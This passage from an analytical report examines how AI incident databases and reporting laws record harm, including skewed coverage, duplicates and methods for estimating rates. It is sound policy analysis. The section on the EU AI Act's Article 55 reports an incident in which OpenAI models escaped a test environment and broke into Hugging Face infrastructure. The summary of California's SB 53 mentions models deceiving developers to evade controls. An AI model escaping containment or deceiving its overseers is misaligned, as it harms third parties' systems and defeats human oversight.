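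Mengesha and colleagues use a credit model as their example of a harm with a low chance of inclusion in incident records. In a similar example, Rosa lives in a country where few people speak English, and her bank charges more in her postcode because its credit model reflects the higher rate of past defaults there. The model's forecasts are accurate on average, but Rosa has never missed a payment. She sees only the rate the bank offers her and can't compare it with the rate for a similar borrower across town. If she suspects something, she will probably blame the bank's policy, not its software. Only the bank has the data that would reveal the pattern, and it has no reason to publish them. It replaces the model after a few years.

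The table follows 1,000 cases of each kind through the filters, with invented pass rates.

| Filter | Chatbot errors that pass | Chatbot errors left | Credit cases that pass | Credit cases left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 90% | 900 | 60% | 600 |
| Attribution | 90% | 810 | 60% | 360 |
| Recording | 90% | 729 | 70% | 252 |
| Disclosure | 90% | 656 | 50% | 126 |
| Capture | 80% | 525 | 50% | 63 |
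| Scope | 90% | 472 | 60% | 38 |

At each filter, a chatbot error is less than twice as likely as a credit case to pass, yet the database ends up with 12 times as many chatbot errors. Fixing one filter would not help much. If the editors captured every credit report that reached the fifth stage, they would have 76 credit cases instead of 38, still less than a sixth of the number of chatbot errors.

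The second filter is especially likely to exclude harm from normal operation, because a model that forecasts accurately has not obviously failed. Automated collection can miss this kind of harm too. According to the OECD, its monitor retrieves only news events tagged with an AI concept, such as machine learning or facial recognition. An article about "the bank's software" might not get such a tag.

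*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of 202 privacy and ethical incidents that became public, found that AI developers and users reported too few incidents themselves. Most harms therefore become public only if a journalist reports them.

### Media attention

Most AI incidents get little coverage. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset that groups news reports about AI risks by event, contains 54,386 groups. About 30 percent of the groups contain a single report, and only 3.5 percent contain more than 20. A volunteer who submits articles they come across in the news will see the most heavily covered events many times and miss most of the others.

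Journalists' interests also change. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian used software to group the AIID's reports by subject in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (2024). Robots and self-driving cars were prominent from 2015 to 2018. Coverage of robots then declined, and by 2019 journalists had turned to systems with wider social effects, such as predictive policing. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, they turned to chatbots and deepfakes. Robots and predictive policing probably still caused harm after journalists moved to other subjects.

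The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) tracks such shifts in the AIM by sorting the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and measuring each theme's share of the coverage. Some shares rose, some rose only temporarily, and others declined.

Shares have the advantage of not rising merely because newspapers write more about AI in general, but a theme's share can fall while the harm gets worse. Suppose the monitor has 200 entries one month, including 20 on recommendation systems, and 600 a year later, including 30 on recommendation systems. Entries on recommendation systems have risen by half, but their share has dropped from 10 percent to 5 because deepfake scams have multiplied. A reader who saw only the shares might conclude that recommendation systems had become safer.

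The same problem affects comparisons with AI news as a whole. The OECD (2025) noted that AI incidents seemed to be getting more media attention but had fallen as a share of all AI news. The falling share could mean that AI was becoming safer relative to its use, or that newspapers were publishing many more articles about other AI topics, such as chip companies.

### Country and language

In May 2024, AIAAIC listed 905 incidents and the AIID 657. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, identified the countries and companies that appeared most often. The AIID had no field for country, so they used the companies that deployed the systems as a rough substitute.

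| Country (AIAAIC) | Share of incidents | Deployer (AIID) | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 46.9% | Tesla | 6% |
| United Kingdom | 6.5% | Facebook | 6% |
| China | 5.9% | Google | 4% |
| India | 2.3% | Amazon | 3% |
| Canada | 2.0% | OpenAI | 3% |

The table leaves out incidents that AIAAIC marked as global and those whose deployer the AIID listed as unknown. All five companies are American. The eight outlets that supplied the most reports to the AIID, led by The Guardian with 143, all publish mainly in English.

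These shares do not prove bias, because American companies build many of the most widely used systems, and a firm with a billion users has more opportunities to harm someone than a firm with a thousand. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that large technology companies had developed or deployed the system in 35 percent of the AIID's incidents, and their scale could help explain that share too. Still, India has more than four times as many people as the United States and had one-twentieth as many incidents in AIAAIC. India also has a large English-language press, so language cannot be the whole explanation. Contributors may read American and British newspapers more often than Indian ones.

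A better test is to search for incidents in a neglected country. Atherton did this for Kosovo in the spring and summer of 2026. Reports of fake videos around its election prompted him to search the local coverage, working backwards in time, for incidents that the foreign press had ignored. The new entries included at least 15 incidents from Kosovo, a country of about 1.6 million people, that had been missing because nobody had looked for them.

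### Editors and contributors

The search in Kosovo also shows how one person's project can change the apparent pattern of harm. Of the 25 entries that Atherton grouped as political and civic influence operations in that quarter, 14 concerned Kosovo. Without those 14, the theme would have dropped from second-largest in the quarter to a tie for sixth.

The previous quarter was similar. Its largest theme was scams that used synthetic media. At least nine of the 22 entries came from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, and one dated from 2023. Atherton explained in May that he had been searching news outlets and fact-checking services in south-eastern Europe for incidents the database had missed.

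Searches like these correct the geographical bias but may strengthen the bias toward misuse. Fact-checkers examine false images and videos one at a time, so their archives contain many deepfakes and little about credit models or shift schedules. A database that expands into new countries through fact-checking services will record more misuse there, and the share of its entries about unintended harm from systems that worked as designed may fall.

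The AIID took in fewer reports in 2022, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a limitation in data collection and not to a real decline in incidents. Comparisons often start from 2022, and measuring from an unusually low year exaggerates growth, although editors may since have filled some of the gap by adding older incidents. Booth (2026), for example, reported in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that incidents rose by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, and that those involving malicious actors had increased eightfold since 2022. Atherton told Booth that part of the rise reflected closer media scrutiny of AI.

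Anyone can submit incidents to the AIID, but a small group of people makes most of the submissions. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions received by May 2026, or 84 percent, an average of 40 each. Anonymous contributors had made the rest. A few people submitted far more than that average. In Agarwal and Nene's data from 2024, Atherton alone had submitted 23 percent of the incidents, and four named people had submitted almost half.

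Correspondence with contributors indicates that most submit incidents they happen to read about. Some also use keyword alerts, and some use language models or Google Translate to cover foreign news. So the database depends heavily on what a small group of people read and find interesting. For example, Richards and colleagues found seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter and suggested the number might reflect the interests of a small team of editors who had submitted many of the reports.

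The number of reports attached to an incident is also a poor measure of public interest. It ranged from 1 to 58, but often a single person had submitted most of them. One prolific submitter said they stopped looking for articles when new ones added nothing or when they ran out of time.

The AIM does not depend on volunteers, but its software has changed. It used older machine-learning techniques until November 2024, and the OECD has been relabelling earlier entries with its newer method. Until it finishes, a change in the count around that date could be due to the software.

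### Entries that overstate harm

The databases also contain duplicate entries for some events, partly because the AIM gathers articles about an event over a four-day window, and later coverage can create a new entry. News of a lawsuit, for example, can arrive over several years, as the plaintiff files it, the jury decides it and the company appeals. The software compares each new event with the ten most similar existing entries and may combine them, but it misses some duplicates.

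Mengesha and colleagues measured the effect on one topic by searching both collections for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage suicide or self-harm.

| AIM entries | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Entries that matched | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases left after removing duplicates and composite narratives | 1 | 3 |

The problem appears to have grown almost tenfold in a year if we count raw entries, but threefold if we count individual cases. There were so few cases that the threefold increase could be due to chance.

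Composite narratives cause a different problem in the AIID, because a single entry can cover thousands of harms. The same search found two matching entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide. For 2025 it found 12, of which six concerned individuals, three were reports of safety tests, and three were composite narratives. The researchers used a language model to estimate how many harms each entry covered, and the totals were 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Two of the composite narratives accounted for nearly all of the increase, including one based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

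A company's statement that its system affected thousands of people may describe the scale of the problem far better than a handful of news stories do. But counting the statement as one incident ignores thousands of people, while using its full number lets one company's decision to publish outweigh all the other entries in the database.

Combining databases can add further duplicates. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) analysed 9,705 entries, the sum of 1,200 from the AIID, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from the AIM. An incident in all three could therefore appear three times, and the AIM's selection of news dominates the results. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents from the same three collections, describes a more careful method, which joins records that share an article or an AIID number, then uses a language model to compare similar records dated within 45 days of each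 other. The method also treats later lawsuits, fines and recalls as part of the original incident. It could still count a lawsuit reported three months after the event as a separate incident if the two records share no article.

The share of incidents that each collection supplies also depends on the topic. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) assembled 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. The AIM is about ten times the size of the AIID but supplied 24 times as many of these incidents. This may be partly because the study included credible risks of harm, which the AIM lists as hazards. The researchers also removed duplicates, and if they usually kept the AIM's copy, the counts would understate how many of these incidents the other two collections had recorded.

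Some entries may describe harm that never happened. The AIID accepts alleged harm, so a claim can enter the database long before a court examines it. Such untested claims are especially common for harm from normal operation, which may leave no physical evidence like the broken glass from a robot crashing into a bus shelter. When a program ranks employees, outsiders may have only the complaint and the company's denial. The pricing and employment group in Atherton's latest roundup, for example, includes allegations that Eightfold's hiring tools secretly scored job applicants and that Meta's AI-assisted layoffs fell disproportionately on employees on protected leave.

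Mengesha and colleagues argue that because so many harms go unreported, even a database with some double counting probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most types of harm. This is a fair argument about totals, but it doesn't help with comparing types of harm, because duplicates accumulate around the stories that already get the most coverage. For example, a widely reported chatbot lawsuit may have five entries while Rosa's postcode has none.

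### Slow violence and integration harm

The literary scholar Rob Nixon coined the term "slow violence" in *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011) for harm that happens gradually and out of sight, such as the effects of toxic waste leaking into a village's water for decades. News organisations are much better at covering an explosion at a chemical plant than a leak like this. Mengesha and colleagues cite Nixon to explain why news-based databases over-represent acute and dramatic events.

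Simon Mylius, who works on the MIT tracker, told Booth much the same about AI. Privacy problems and the erosion of rights are less obvious in any single incident, he said, but "they add up to quite significant harms overall".

Harm that builds up slowly is hard to record in a database of events. *RiskNet*'s software identified about 777,000 news reports related to AI risks but classified only 265,000 of them, roughly a third, as reports of particular events. Many of the others were probably opinion pieces or policy news, but an article about years of unstable work shifts across an industry could also be among them.

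Integration harm, Hoffmann's term for the side effects of a working system, is often slow and diffuse. Patients whom the health-risk score passed over could not have known that they were sicker than their ranking implied, and the bias came to light because researchers obtained the hospital's records. It is therefore reasonable to think that the databases under-represent integration harm. The filters alone do not prove this, since such harm could also be scarce in the records because it is rare.

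Suppose a database contains 100 AI failures and 10 integration harms. Each count equals the number of cases that occurred multiplied by the share that passed all six filters, so the same counts could result from very different numbers of actual cases.

| | Failures that pass | Failures that occurred | Integration harms that pass | Integration harms that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integration harm is rare | 40% | 250 | 40% | 25 |
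| Integration harm is hidden | 40% | 250 | 4% | 250 |

Choosing between the two rows requires knowing the pass rates, which Mengesha and colleagues did not measure. They ranked harms by chance of inclusion, using their judgement of how detection, reporting and news coverage work. The ranking is sensible, but repeating it does not add independent evidence that many cases are missing.

The gap may be smaller than the example with Rosa suggests, for two reasons. First, AI failures can also be slow and hidden. The faulty Arkansas care algorithm cut people's hours without the agency noticing, and a lawsuit exposed it. If the databases miss many failures like that one, both kinds of harm are under-recorded, and integration harm's share of the total could be roughly right. Second, some integration harm is easy to see. The trials over Instagram and YouTube received heavy coverage because the products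 were famous and the alleged victims were children. The missing cases are more likely to involve lenders, employers and landlords, whose software the public never sees.

Surveys and official statistics can reveal harms that never become news, but attributing those harms to software is difficult. Schneider and Harknett's survey of hourly workers could not show how much of the instability in their schedules came from software. To test directly whether integration harm is rare or just unrecorded, researchers could draw a random sample of, say, 200 credit and scheduling programs in use, check each for harm, and count how many of the harmful ones appear in any database. Finding 60 harmful programs, with only two in the databases, would mean that integration harm is common and mostly unrecorded, while finding only three harmful programs would mean that its scarcity in the records is mostly real.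 Such a study would need access that few lenders or employers would grant voluntarily.

### What a biased sample can show

Richards and colleagues accept that the AIID cannot show how often AI harms people, so they study how companies, governments and the public react to the incidents it contains. The data they downloaded in March 2025 covered 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Since 2023 the database's editors have tagged reports that contain a response to an incident. The researchers read all 638 reports on the 48 incidents that had at least one tagged report.

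The AIID defines a response as a public, official statement from someone allegedly responsible for the system. Only 5 of the 163 tagged reports met this definition. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its launch in 2016. Another was a report by a security company whose patrol robot had collided with a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. The five statements contained promises of improvement but almost no technical detail about what had gone wrong. Most of the other tagged reports contained comments that a journalist or regulator had obtained from the company, or reactions from victims, parents and politicians.

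Richards and colleagues found that incidents drew a response less often when it was clear whom to blame. A single known organisation had both built and deployed the system in 45 percent of all incidents, but in only 33 percent of those with a response. Neither the developer nor the deployer was known in 9.4 percent of all incidents, but in 29 percent of those with a response. That is about 14 incidents, compared with the four or five expected if responses were spread evenly.

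Four-fifths of the incidents with no known developer or deployer involved deepfakes. The researchers suggest that people demanded new laws partly because victims had nobody to hold responsible. The data may exaggerate this pattern in two ways. The unknown maker of a deepfake cannot issue an official statement, so every tagged "response" must come from someone else. Deepfakes also became common at about the time editors began tagging, so responses to earlier incidents may be missing. For example, within a day of the 2014 newspaper story, Starbucks promised to change its schedules, but a promise that old could easily lack a tag.

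The victim's status may also affect how a company responds. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay insulted users, but began an investigation within a month when one of its systems harmed an organisation. When large technology companies harmed users of their own systems, the most substantial responses came after regulators or legislators had applied existing trade or data laws. The researchers call this evidence tentative because it rests on a handful of cases.

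Comparing incidents within the database avoids the question of how many are missing, but only if the filters affect them equally. An official response can make an incident more likely to be recorded. Suppose consumer products and government systems each cause 1,000 incidents, and 100 of each draw an official response. The database captures half of the consumer incidents, with or without a response. It also captures half of the government incidents with a response, but only 5 percent of the others, because reporters rarely hear about them. It would then contain 500 consumer incidents, 10 percent of them with a response, and 95 government incidents, 53 percent with a response. Governments would look five times as responsive as companies, even though both responded to 10 percent of their incidents.

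Governments looked unresponsive in the real data, so this bias does not explain the result. Richards and colleagues examined incidents in which a government agency had used a known developer's system and harmed the public. They found only one response, even though some of the harms were as serious as wrongful arrest. In that case, the Detroit police changed their rules on facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. Other agencies may have issued statements that nobody submitted to the database.

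The most reliable findings come from following single incidents, because these findings do not depend on how typical the incident is. In 2023, fake nude images of girls at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, allegedly circulated among students. The AIID has 21 tagged responses to the case, which together show who acted and in what order. A parent wrote to other parents, and the school promised to teach students about the misuse of AI. The police investigated but never recovered an image. A 14-year-old student and her mother lobbied in Washington, New Jersey committed to drafting a new law, and two members of Congress reintroduced a federal bill.

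## What compulsory reports capture and leave out

News-based records miss many harms because nobody tells a journalist about them. A legal duty to report can capture these harms by requiring companies to tell a regulator about them, whether or not they are newsworthy. But companies can't report harms they never notice, and they don't have to report harms that fall outside the legal definition. Both problems appear in two long-running American reporting systems, one for cars and one for medical devices.

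### Crash reports

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, has required reports of some crashes since 2021. Its order covers two technologies. An automated driving system does all the driving under certain conditions, as in a driverless taxi. A "Level 2" driver-assistance system steers and controls the speed but needs a driver who watches the road. A crash can be reportable if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Reports must come from 106 named manufacturers and operators, not drivers, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), which sets out the current reporting criteria.

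| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A tow-away | Report within five days | No report |
| Only property damage, above $1,000 | Report the following month | No report |
| Less damage, but the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report the following month | No report |
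| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the car | No report | No report |

An amendment that took effect in June 2025 introduced the $1,000 threshold. Under the amendment, companies also no longer have to file a report for months without a crash, or repeat what another company has already reported. NHTSA estimates that the paperwork will take 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319. It expects about 5,425 crash reports a year on automated driving and 3,704 on driver assistance. Because the rules changed, a fall in reports after June 2025 would not prove that the cars had become safer.

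The order requires reports based on what happened in the crash, whatever the cause. If someone is taken to hospital, the company has to report it whether its software misread the road or worked as the designers intended, even if the company has only heard an allegation. Unlike the news-based records, these reports do not depend on someone recognising an AI failure.

Compulsory reports can miss crashes that manufacturers don't know about. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page, most cars with driver assistance belong to private owners, and some of these cars send little or no data back to the manufacturer. The manufacturer may not hear about a crash unless the owner gets in touch, and even then may not learn that the system was on. A company whose cars transmit detailed data can therefore report more crashes than a rival with equally safe cars.

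The order also leaves out harm that occurs without a collision. Suppose a driverless taxi stops in a narrow street because it was designed to stop in uncertain situations, and it delays an ambulance by four minutes. The company doesn't have to report this because no vehicle hit anything. Commenters asked NHTSA to add near misses, but it refused because this would increase the burden on companies. NHTSA describes the order as an early warning of safety defects, and a taxi that stops as designed may not have a defect.

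### Medical-device reports

American manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain problems with medical devices to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), mainly deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 in a dataset of 823 AI devices. A machine that identifies bacteria accounted for 319 of the reports and a blood glucose monitor for 275, together 63 percent. According to the study, more than 98 percent of the reports came from fewer than five devices, although the four largest product categories in its own breakdown add up to only 82 percent. Either figure shows heavy concentration, but not that these products were the worst. Their manufacturers may have been more diligent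 about reporting, and nobody knows how often people used each device.

The reports often lack basic facts. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, 32 percent had no date, and 30 percent did not give the reporter's occupation. Among reports on medical devices in general, 90 percent lacked the location, 22 percent the date and 13 percent the occupation. Some labels were also misleading. Two reports recorded a death, but in both the family had indicated that the glucose monitor was not to blame. In another case, the company reported an injury after a heart analysis missed a patient's disease, then found that a human analyst had made the mistake.

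A lack of reports is weak evidence that a device is safe. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched for 903 AI devices in the FDA's database and in safety notices from 18 European countries, and found nothing on 826 of them. Those 826 included 22 of the 43 devices in the study that were recalled. The researchers searched by product and company name, so they may have missed some reports.

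About 91 percent of the reports that Babic and colleagues studied describe malfunctions, a category that fits AI predictions poorly. If a device estimates that a patient has an 80 percent chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the estimate may still be right, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it estimates an 80 percent chance for each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is wrong. No single patient's report would reveal this problem, or the racial bias in the health-risk score.

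### Duties written for AI

The EU's AI Act creates two duties to report a "serious incident". It defines this as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

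Article 73 applies to companies that supply "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many tools for hiring and credit scoring. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a company has up to 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, 10 if someone has died, and two if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or is a widespread infringement, meaning it breaks EU law and harms people across several countries.

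Article 73 formally took effect on 2 August 2026, but it has little to apply to yet. Under *Article 113* of the amended Act, the sections that define and regulate high-risk systems take effect on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. For AI built into products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). Reports under Article 73 should therefore begin in December 2027.

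Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind the leading chatbots. Their developers must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office. The duty has existed since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Three weeks after that date, the office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

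An early test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office about it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the law required a report in this case but may not in future ones. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says that in November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU. This suggests that the reports had not given the Commission a full count.

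California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies only to developers of the largest models. They must report the following to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days:

- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident;
- a death or injury that results from a loss of control over a model, or from someone stealing or tampering with it;
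- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty from 2027, with a 72-hour deadline. Mengesha and colleagues describe both laws as even narrower than the EU's and note that neither requires public disclosure of the incidents.

### Three test cases

An AI system can work as designed and still harm people. A social media feed holds users' attention and leaves some of them depressed. A scheduling program matches café staff to demand and makes their incomes unstable. A driverless taxi in Phoenix brakes as its designers specified but still hits a van, and a passenger goes to hospital.

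| Duty | Feed | Scheduler | Taxi crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| US crash order | No | No | Yes, within five days |
| US medical-device rules | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No, because ordinary feeds are not on the high-risk list | Possibly, if the program counts as high-risk and breaches workers' rights on a large scale | No, even in Europe, because separate vehicle rules apply |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
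| California and New York | No | No | No |

Article 55 is unlikely to apply to any of the three because it covers incidents involving general-purpose models, which these systems do not need. The taxi crash closely fits the AI Act's definition of a serious incident if the passenger's injury is serious, but the Act leaves cars to other legislation.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance. A feed that holds attention and a scheduler that cuts the wage bill are performing as planned, so this definition would exclude most of the harm they cause even if legislators added such systems to the high-risk list.

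Causation is also harder to establish for a feed than for the taxi collision, where the passenger was clearly unhurt beforehand. The draft treats an incident as the cause of a harm if the harm would probably not have occurred without it. Suppose 200,000 of a feed's 10 million users would become seriously depressed in a given year anyway, and the feed raises the number to 210,000. The feed has harmed 10,000 people, but the chance that it made the difference for any one of the 210,000 is only about 1 in 21. If the company judged each case separately, and nothing distinguished the 10,000 from the rest, it would never have to report one.

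The severity requirement is harder for the scheduler's harms to meet. Under the draft, a psychological illness is serious if it stops someone from carrying on significant activities, so most baristas who sleep badly would not qualify. Harm to property must make an item unusable and exceed 5 percent of its purchase price, a test that doesn't fit lost wages because they have no purchase price.

The clause on fundamental rights, which does not require an injury, is the most likely to cover harm from normal operation. The draft's examples include a credit-scoring system that excludes people who live in certain neighbourhoods. Such a system might predict defaults accurately and still be reportable, so the draft is inconsistent about what counts as a deviation. But the draft would limit reports to breaches that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale. The case of Rosa, whose bank charges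 more in her postcode, might qualify if enough of her neighbours also pay more and the practice is illegal. Someone at the bank or its software supplier would still have to look for the pattern.

The EU's existing rules for medical devices, which the draft quotes in a footnote, define incidents more broadly. They include "any undesirable side-effect", even when the device has not malfunctioned. Applied to a scheduling program, this definition could cover unstable hours. It would also leave open which side effects are bad enough to report, since almost every management tool makes work a little worse for someone.

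### Assessing risk before an incident

The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments even when no incident has triggered them. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess their "systemic risks" at least once a year, and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. These include serious harm to users' physical and mental well-being, and platforms must consider how their recommendation systems contribute. They must then take steps to reduce the risks, pay for an independent audit and publish a report on the results.

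This law covers the feed. The platform does not have to identify which of the 210,000 depressed users it harmed, because an average effect can count as a risk. The Commission's preliminary findings on addictive design are based on the same law.

The main weakness is that each platform writes its own assessment and can choose which figures to present, as Meta did with self-harm content on Instagram. An auditor can question these choices, but the platform pays the auditor and holds most of the data. An assessment is also a judgement about risk, so it cannot be added to an incident count.

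The scheduling program falls outside the law because a café chain is not an online platform. The AI Act similarly requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using them. This requirement begins on 2 December 2027, and Uuk reports that the Commission is consulting on a template until January. It mainly covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that assess credit or price life and health insurance. Rosa's bank would have to consider the effect on people like her if it operated in the EU, but an ordinary private employer would not.

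### Combining several kinds of report

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes that the United States combine three reporting channels under one set of federal standards. Companies would have to report certain incidents, professionals and organisations could report others voluntarily, and members of the public and journalists could submit what they saw. An independent agency would investigate the most significant cases, as accident boards do in transport. The proposal draws on experience in other industries, such as healthcare, where voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare.

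The public channel would matter most for the scheduler. One barista's complaint about a late rota proves little, but 500 complaints from workers at different chains that use the same program would give investigators a reason to examine it. The channel would not help people who cannot tell that anything has happened to them, such as the patients whom the health-risk score ranked too low.

Regular performance reports could cover those patients. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers of AI devices file an update every quarter if their data or the conditions of use have changed, and check how the device performs for different groups. The check would need the right comparison, because testing only the health-risk score's cost forecasts would have shown no problem.

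### Cost, liability and secrecy

Companies object to the burden of reporting. NHTSA's estimate works out at two hours per report, or about 175 hours a year for the average company, which is modest for a carmaker. A carmaker can describe a crash once it hears about it, but to report on a feed's effect on depression, a platform would have to run experiments, which take far more work than filling in a form. Regulators have limited time too. In its draft, the Commission defends the focus on serious incidents partly on the grounds that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action.

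Companies also fear that a report will become evidence against them. The Commission has said that reporting a serious incident under Article 55 is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That may not fully reassure lawyers, because the facts in a report could still help a plaintiff. A company can lower this risk by collecting less data or commissioning less internal research. A duty to report is therefore weak without a duty to keep records or look for harm. The AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, but Mengesha and colleagues note that it does not specify how to analyse the data.

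Secrecy limits what outsiders can learn from compulsory reports. NHTSA publishes crash data monthly, but companies can ask it to withhold three details: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating in the conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Without the last two, a reader often cannot tell a malfunction from a system that worked as designed. In the EU, reports under the AI Act will go to different authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues found no requirement to combine or publish them.

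Some of the secrecy protects people outside the company, since records of what an AI agent did for a user may include private messages or browsing history. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that companies keep activity logs and technical documents and give them to investigators on request. Investigators could then check whether a system had followed its instructions, but journalists and most researchers would depend on what the investigators published.

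## From incident counts to rates of harm

Even a complete list of incidents would not show whether an AI system was becoming more dangerous, because the number of incidents also depends on how much people use it. The number on record is the product of three factors:

recorded incidents = exposure × harms per unit of exposure × share of harms recorded

Exposure is the number of opportunities for a harm to occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. Suppose a database has 20 entries about a chatbot one year and 40 the next. A doubling of exposure, or of any other single factor that determines the count, could explain the rise.

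| | Conversations | Harms per million conversations | Share of harms recorded | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 million | 10 | 2% | 20 |
| Second year, if use doubled | 200 million | 10 | 2% | 40 |
| Second year, if danger doubled | 100 million | 20 | 2% | 40 |
| Second year, if reporting doubled | 100 million | 10 | 4% | 40 |

A regulator would want the developer to fix the chatbot if it had become more dangerous, but there would be nothing new to fix if newspapers had only covered it more.

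Research on incidents often still reports only counts. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, for example, gives yearly counts of the most common failures in incidents involving children, but not the number of children who used each kind of product. Claims based on counts can also spread quickly. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe how the AIID's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model", and four days later a Guardian headline attributed a similar claim to a "study".

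### A check against California's crash reports

Self-driving cars are a rare case in which outsiders can separate the three factors. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year.

Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AIID's entries on self-driving cars from January 2019 to February 2025. The AIID recorded 0 to 4 incidents a month, while the state recorded 0 to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. Allowing for late news coverage raised it to 0.20 at most. Some of the mismatch arose because the AIID's entries included Teslas under human supervision and a few crashes outside California. Even so, anyone who used the AIID alone to judge when collisions were rising would have done little better than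 chance.

The researchers also divided the AIID's incidents by the miles driven in California from December 2020 to November 2024. The monthly count stayed almost flat while the rate per mile fell, which suggests that the cars were becoming safer as companies drove them more. But incidents were so few that a trend of this size would appear by chance more than a quarter of the time if the true rate were constant.

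### A method borrowed from epidemiology

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to estimate rates when the data are worse than California's. The analyst begins with a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which events count as harm, and over what period. For the scheduling program at Starbucks, the question might be how many American café workers whose shifts are set by a program got less than a week's notice of their hours in 2025. To write this question, the analyst must decide whether short notice is itself a harm or whether only lost sleep and income count.

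The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best evidence available:

1. a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports;
2. a combination of partial sources and proxy measures;
3. a plausible range from experts;
4. no estimate at all, if the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts cannot agree.

The result deserves only as much confidence as the weaker of the two estimates. Declining to estimate is a valid result in this method because it shows which data are missing. Otherwise, the two trends together determine which of four labels applies.

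| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per unit of exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per unit of exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

The labels give the direction of a change but not its size. Total harm can still grow under the "mitigating" label if exposure rises faster than the rate of harm falls.

### Chatbots and self-harm

The main example is conversations in which American users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A conversation counts as harmful if the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it. The example covers 2024 and 2025 as separate periods.

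No source gives the number of such conversations, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated it from partial data. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025, of whom about 18 percent were American. After adjusting for other companies' chatbots, they estimated that weekly American users grew from 34 million to 243 million over that period.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15 percent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Platformer calculated that this was about 1.2 million people a week, based on more than 800 million weekly users worldwide. For American users of all chatbots in December 2025, the same rate gives about 365,000 a week, or 1.6 million over the month.

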